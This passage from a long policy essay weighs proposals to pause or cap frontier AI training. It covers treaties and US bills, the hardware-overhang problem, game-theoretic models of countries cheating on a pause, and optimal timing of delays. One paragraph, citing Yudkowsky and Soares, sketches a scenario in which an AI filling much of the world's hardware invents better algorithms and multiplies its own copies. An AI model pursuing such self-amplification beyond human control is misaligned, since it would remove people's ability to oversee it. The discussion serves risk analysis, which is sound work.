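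CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety plans that companies write and publish. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty on similar lines, with a compute threshold above which developers would face strict oversight and audits by an international network of government institutes. Such a treaty would develop some of the capabilities needed for a cap, since regulators would learn to measure training runs and check what companies report.

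Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would now let the government block dangerous models.

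The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But it would not limit hardware, so companies could keep adding chips while they waited. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after the bill passed. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would have grown 32-fold by then.

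### The case against a cap

Many critics think compute is a poor measure of danger. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper from Cohere, which sells AI models, argues that compute does not determine what a model can do, and that ability does not determine how risky the model is. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports the first point. By Aguirre's figures, it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, but it far surpasses people at its task. A narrow system that helped someone design a virus might also fall far below any cap. Specialists have not agreed on a number either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

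MIRI accepts most of these points but replies that compute tracks ability reasonably well in general-purpose systems, especially if methods stop changing, and that outsiders can verify the amount of compute. This is a fair defence of a cap meant to stop AGI, but not of one meant to stop every dangerous use of AI. The defence is weaker for plans that let research continue, because the link between compute and ability then changes every year.

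A cap would also deprive the world of whatever benefits better AI could have brought. Aguirre thinks specialized tools could deliver nearly all of them, though he counts slower progress against disease as a real loss. He argues that waiting is still the better choice, since almost everyone would get the benefits later, while a disaster would be permanent. But about 60 million people die each year, and those who die during the pause would get none of those later benefits.

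How long a pause could last before it lost more lives than it saved depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of extinction, which is an expected loss of about 800 million of the people now alive, or 13 years of deaths from all causes. If safe AGI would immediately end all death, and a pause removed the whole risk, a pause of up to 13 years would save more of the present population than it lost. AGI would surely prevent only some deaths, and not at once, so the limit is probably decades. It would be shorter if the risk were smaller or if the pause removed only part of it, and longer for anyone who also counts future generations.

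A harder objection to answer is that the treaty would concentrate power. The United States and China would decide what AI the whole world could build, and they would track researchers and inspect private computers to enforce the decision. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping them narrow and open to scrutiny. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That could happen only if someone knew how to control one, and they think nobody yet does. Someone who expects AI to stay spread among many competing companies would see the treaty itself as the greater concentration of power. The treaty has no end date, and the council could lift it only if both governments agreed.

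## Would a pause only postpone a faster advance?

A treaty that stops AI training does not necessarily stop chip production. If fabs keep running, chips accumulate, and companies can use them as soon as AI development resumes. Researchers call this stockpile a hardware overhang. If it is large enough, AI could advance faster after a pause than it would have without one, and make up much of the lost time.

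### How much could pile up

If training stopped for two years while the world's compute kept doubling every six months, the pause would end with 16 times as much compute as it began with. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and two years at that rate would bring a ninefold increase. Both figures assume that companies would buy chips as fast as before, but a ban on training would remove one of their main reasons to buy. TSMC adjusts how much it builds to match demand, so chips would probably accumulate more slowly during a pause even if nobody limited production.

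If governments also capped production at what was needed to replace worn-out chips, hardware would not accumulate. Ideas still might accumulate, because researchers could look for better methods during the pause and companies could apply them all afterwards. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow this research dramatically, unless the caps were 10 to 100 times lower than what the leading models of 2025 used. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute for experiments as a main input to better methods, so in their model fewer ideas accumulate when the amount of hardware stops growing.

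The table applies their growth law for methods to a two-year pause and assumes that compute doubles every six months wherever it keeps growing. The last column converts the gains into months of progress at the pre-pause pace, when compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold.

| During a two-year pause | Gain in compute | Gain in efficiency | Progress stored up |
|---|---|---|---|
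| Chips and research both continue | 16 times | 12 times | 24 months |
| Chips continue, research stops | 16 times | None | 13 months |
| Compute stays fixed, research continues | None | 3.5 to 5 times | 6 to 7 months |
| Compute stays fixed, research stops | None | None | None |

Companies would still need months to train systems that used these gains, and they might never make up some of the lost time. After the Thai floods, for example, hard-drive prices did not catch up with their earlier downward trend.

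The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted restricts research and allows a limit on chip production, so it could come close to the case in the last row. But *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, argues that stopping research creates its own overhang. Improvements would go undiscovered during the ban, and companies with more money and chips could find them quickly once it ended. The post concludes that if AGI is near, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly raise the top speed of later progress. This is a serious worry if chips accumulate during the ban, but otherwise researchers would resume with no more compute for experiments than they had before.

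### When a faster restart is safer

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modeled what happens when an AI company resumes after a pause. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Ability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at a speed of

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(compute used for research)

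Here φ(F) is how productive research is with an AI of ability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps more with research. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed.

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months and a company that never pauses finishes in 18 months. A company that pauses for the first 12 months resumes with four times the compute it would have started with, so it begins twice as fast. By Gan's equations, it finishes in month 23 instead of month 30, making up almost seven of the 12 months it lost.

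Gan divides the risk of losing control of AI into two parts. The first builds up every month that a dangerous system is in use. The second comes from each step to a stronger system with unknown properties, and in the model it depends only on how far AI advances, not how fast. A company that catches up quickly after a pause spends less time at each dangerous level, which reduces the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. But the company also keeps using its existing system during the pause, which adds to the first risk if that system is dangerous.

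Both effects can be measured as changes in cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose researchers learn nothing about safety during a 12-month pause at the start. The wait adds 0.028 to H and the faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. A later pause reduces risk less, because the system in use during the wait is more dangerous, while the faster progress afterwards removes about as much risk as it does after an early pause. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk.

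The 75% comes from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals by a forecasting group, and is not Gan's estimate. The direction of the result matters here because it is the opposite of the usual worry. In this model, an early pause is safer because of the overhang. If compute had not grown, a pause in which nobody learned anything would only have added risk.

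The result depends on the assumption that a step is equally risky at any speed, which Gan acknowledges may be wrong. A company in a hurry has less time to test each system before it builds the next. After the pause, the company crosses the first levels twice as fast as it would have without one, and the last levels about 35% faster. Steps account for half of the risk in the example, so if the risk of each step rose in proportion to speed, H would rise by at least 0.24, more than the 0.17 by which the pause had reduced it. This calculation is an inference from Gan's equations, but it shows how easily a pause could increase risk instead of reducing it. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has the same concern about compute left unused under an international agreement.

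A company could also leave part of the overhang unused. After a year's pause, it could follow its original path exactly one year late by giving research an eighth of its compute instead of half. Governments could require this, but they would have to enforce it against companies that had enough chips to go much faster. The AI Futures Project suggests also slowing progress by letting companies use only models that are, say, nine months old for AI research. In Gan's model, a longer lag slows progress most near the end, when the systems in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points.

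### Less time to catch a cheat

A growing stock of chips also makes an agreement easier to break. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the model to two rival countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader's existing methods. Copying closes about 11% of the gap each month. The strength of the follower's own research grows with the square root of its compute, so it doubles every year even while the pause holds.

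The leader has to detect cheating and respond before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. The time shrinks even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

Gan then asks when both governments would choose to keep such an agreement. The example gives each country a payoff of 3.2 for advancing alone without an answer, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. Monitoring finds a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month and costs each country 27*m*. If the other side has *w* months to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

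m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

But a country will accept monitoring only if it loses no more from it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can stay within that limit and still deter cheating only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on a country would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it would gain from the agreement.

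Deterrence is a fairly weak standard. In the example, a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would have only a 32% chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values behind them, so the 18.9-month date shouldn't be read as a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

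Cooperation also depends on how likely governments think a catastrophe is. The payoffs assume a 40% chance if both countries race. If governments instead expect the 80% that the model produces, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes the threat credible, and in this case cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

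Gan also counts being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first after its scheduled restart. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

The shrinking window is a bigger problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project recommends a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example.

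### If compute did not grow during the pause

Gan's equations also show what a production cap would change, although the paper doesn't work out this case. The follower's ability, F_B, grows at

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research and the second is copying. The date, t, appears only in e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate of research capacity. If compute stops growing, γ is zero and e^(γt) is always 1, so the time the follower needs to catch up no longer depends on when it starts to cheat. With Gan's other values unchanged, that time would be about 15 months, more than twice the 6.9 months an agreement requires. The agreement could therefore last as long as the payoffs stayed the same. This is an inference from the model, not one of its published results.

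A milder cap, which lets AI chip production continue but stops it from growing, might be enough to keep the agreement stable. Suppose governments held yearly chip output at its 2026 level and chips lasted at most six years. The stock would level off at about six years' output, or four times what exists now. Research capacity would then double and stay there, and the same equation gives a catch-up time of about 10 months.

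A production cap would not prevent gains from better methods. If researchers anywhere kept publishing such methods, a country that cheated could use them to catch up faster, just as it could with more chips.

### Race, slow down or pause late?

Some people who feared AI once cited the overhang as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. They argued that if the best AI systems always needed most of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of fast AIs, and society would have time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in 2023.

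Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They expect AI's abilities to jump at certain thresholds. One AI that filled much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which would soon let a thousand more like it run. They also point out that training could create an overhang without any pause, because the chips that trained a system can run copies of it when training ends. The largest known data centre has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so even if each copy needed a thousand of them, the data centre could run 1,200 copies.

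They also argue that building stronger AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make them want the right things, and that alignment research needs steps that people can only take one after another. Altman's company then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which they take as a sign that his argument was an excuse. But his motives have little bearing on whether the argument is right. A better reason to doubt it is that spending by AI companies now funds much of the growth in chipmaking, so racing adds to the hardware it was supposed to use up.

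In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, lists several arguments for moving fast. Steady progress may make it harder for one group to get far ahead, and people may make better decisions if they can see what AI is able to do. If spending on hardware grows at a fixed rate, pushing ahead now may also slow progress later, so that AGI arrives no sooner but people have more time to learn from early systems. Grace finds these arguments plausible but possibly wrong, and knows of no decisive analysis. She tentatively thinks slowing AI is worth trying.

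She also questions whether countries are in an arms race. In one of her examples, building AI uses up one unit and has a 50% chance of destroying ten units for everyone. Otherwise, a country that builds it alone takes ten units from the other side. A country that builds alone then expects to lose one unit, while it loses nothing if neither side builds, so it should build only if the other side does. In Gan's model, governments are tempted to cheat mainly because they put the risk of a lone advance at 20%. If they put that risk above 34%, with the other values unchanged, they would expect to do worse by cheating than by cooperating, even without monitoring. Persuading governments that AI is dangerous could therefore help an agreement as much as inspecting their data centres.

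The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more worried about pauses. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists over a dozen ways they could backfire. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work could move to secret military projects or to the least cooperative countries. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom also lists an overhang of compute or algorithms, which could build up if hardware and methods keep improving while AI development stops. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run a dangerous system and nobody can control it any more.

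Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and reducing one can make others worse. Limiting chips and research would shrink the overhang, but it would take more surveillance and make a permanent ban easier to maintain. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a forum post, argues that a global pause is highly unlikely. A critic replied that a pause was never the whole proposal, and that governments should start by monitoring compute and clarifying that existing laws apply to AI.

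Bostrom would prefer to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Gan's first model gives this limited support. If safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once, and the gain disappears if early knowledge stays useful. Waiting too long does more harm, since a pause near the end leaves a very dangerous system in use.

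### What would make a delay worth its cost

Bostrom also calculates how long it would be worth waiting for AI to become safer, counting only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year today and that safe superintelligence would cut this to 1 in 1,400. If p is the risk of catastrophe at first and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best delay in years is

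t = (1/r) × ln[p × (1/40 + r) / (1/40 − 1/1,400)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is not to wait. The table applies it to several cases.

| Risk at first | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |

A delay of decades is therefore hard to justify on these terms unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. Counting future generations as well makes it easier to justify.

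The effect of a pause depends heavily on what people do during it. In an example from Gan's second paper, a rival country keeps racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 80% without a pause. If the leader pauses for a year and uses all its chips to serve customers, the chance falls to 71%. If it instead moves the chips from AI research to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. These figures assume that safety research is fairly productive and that the danger ends when the first country finishes. The second assumption is very strong. When both countries pause for two years, the model gives a 7% chance of catastrophe under that assumption and 79% without it, because the follower still has to get through its own dangerous period.

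Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk, and that measurement would help most in deciding whether a delay is worthwhile. It would require testing whether methods developed on today's systems still work on stronger ones. Early pauses look better if they do, but if the methods usually fail, a long early pause would mostly waste time and Bostrom's late pause looks better.

Researchers could also study the overhang itself. AI progress has sped up sharply since 2024, so they could check whether companies now find more serious failures for each gain in ability than they did when progress was slower. If so, speed itself is probably dangerous and a fast restart would be too, although companies might also find more failures because they have become better at detecting them. A company could also hold one research team's compute fixed for a year and measure how much the team's methods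 improved, which would show how quickly ideas accumulate under a cap. Inspectors could practise finding hidden training runs, because how long an agreement can last depends on how quickly they can find them.

Grace mentions uses of a delay that Gan's model leaves out. Relations between countries change often and public opinion can change quickly, so a year's delay might win support for a longer one. Dath ilan's leaders relied less on chance and devoted their delay to the secret alignment project. On Earth, a hardware limit could hinder such research. Gan's model assumes safety research can advance without more chips, but if that research needs large experiments on powerful systems, a cap would have to leave enough compute for them.
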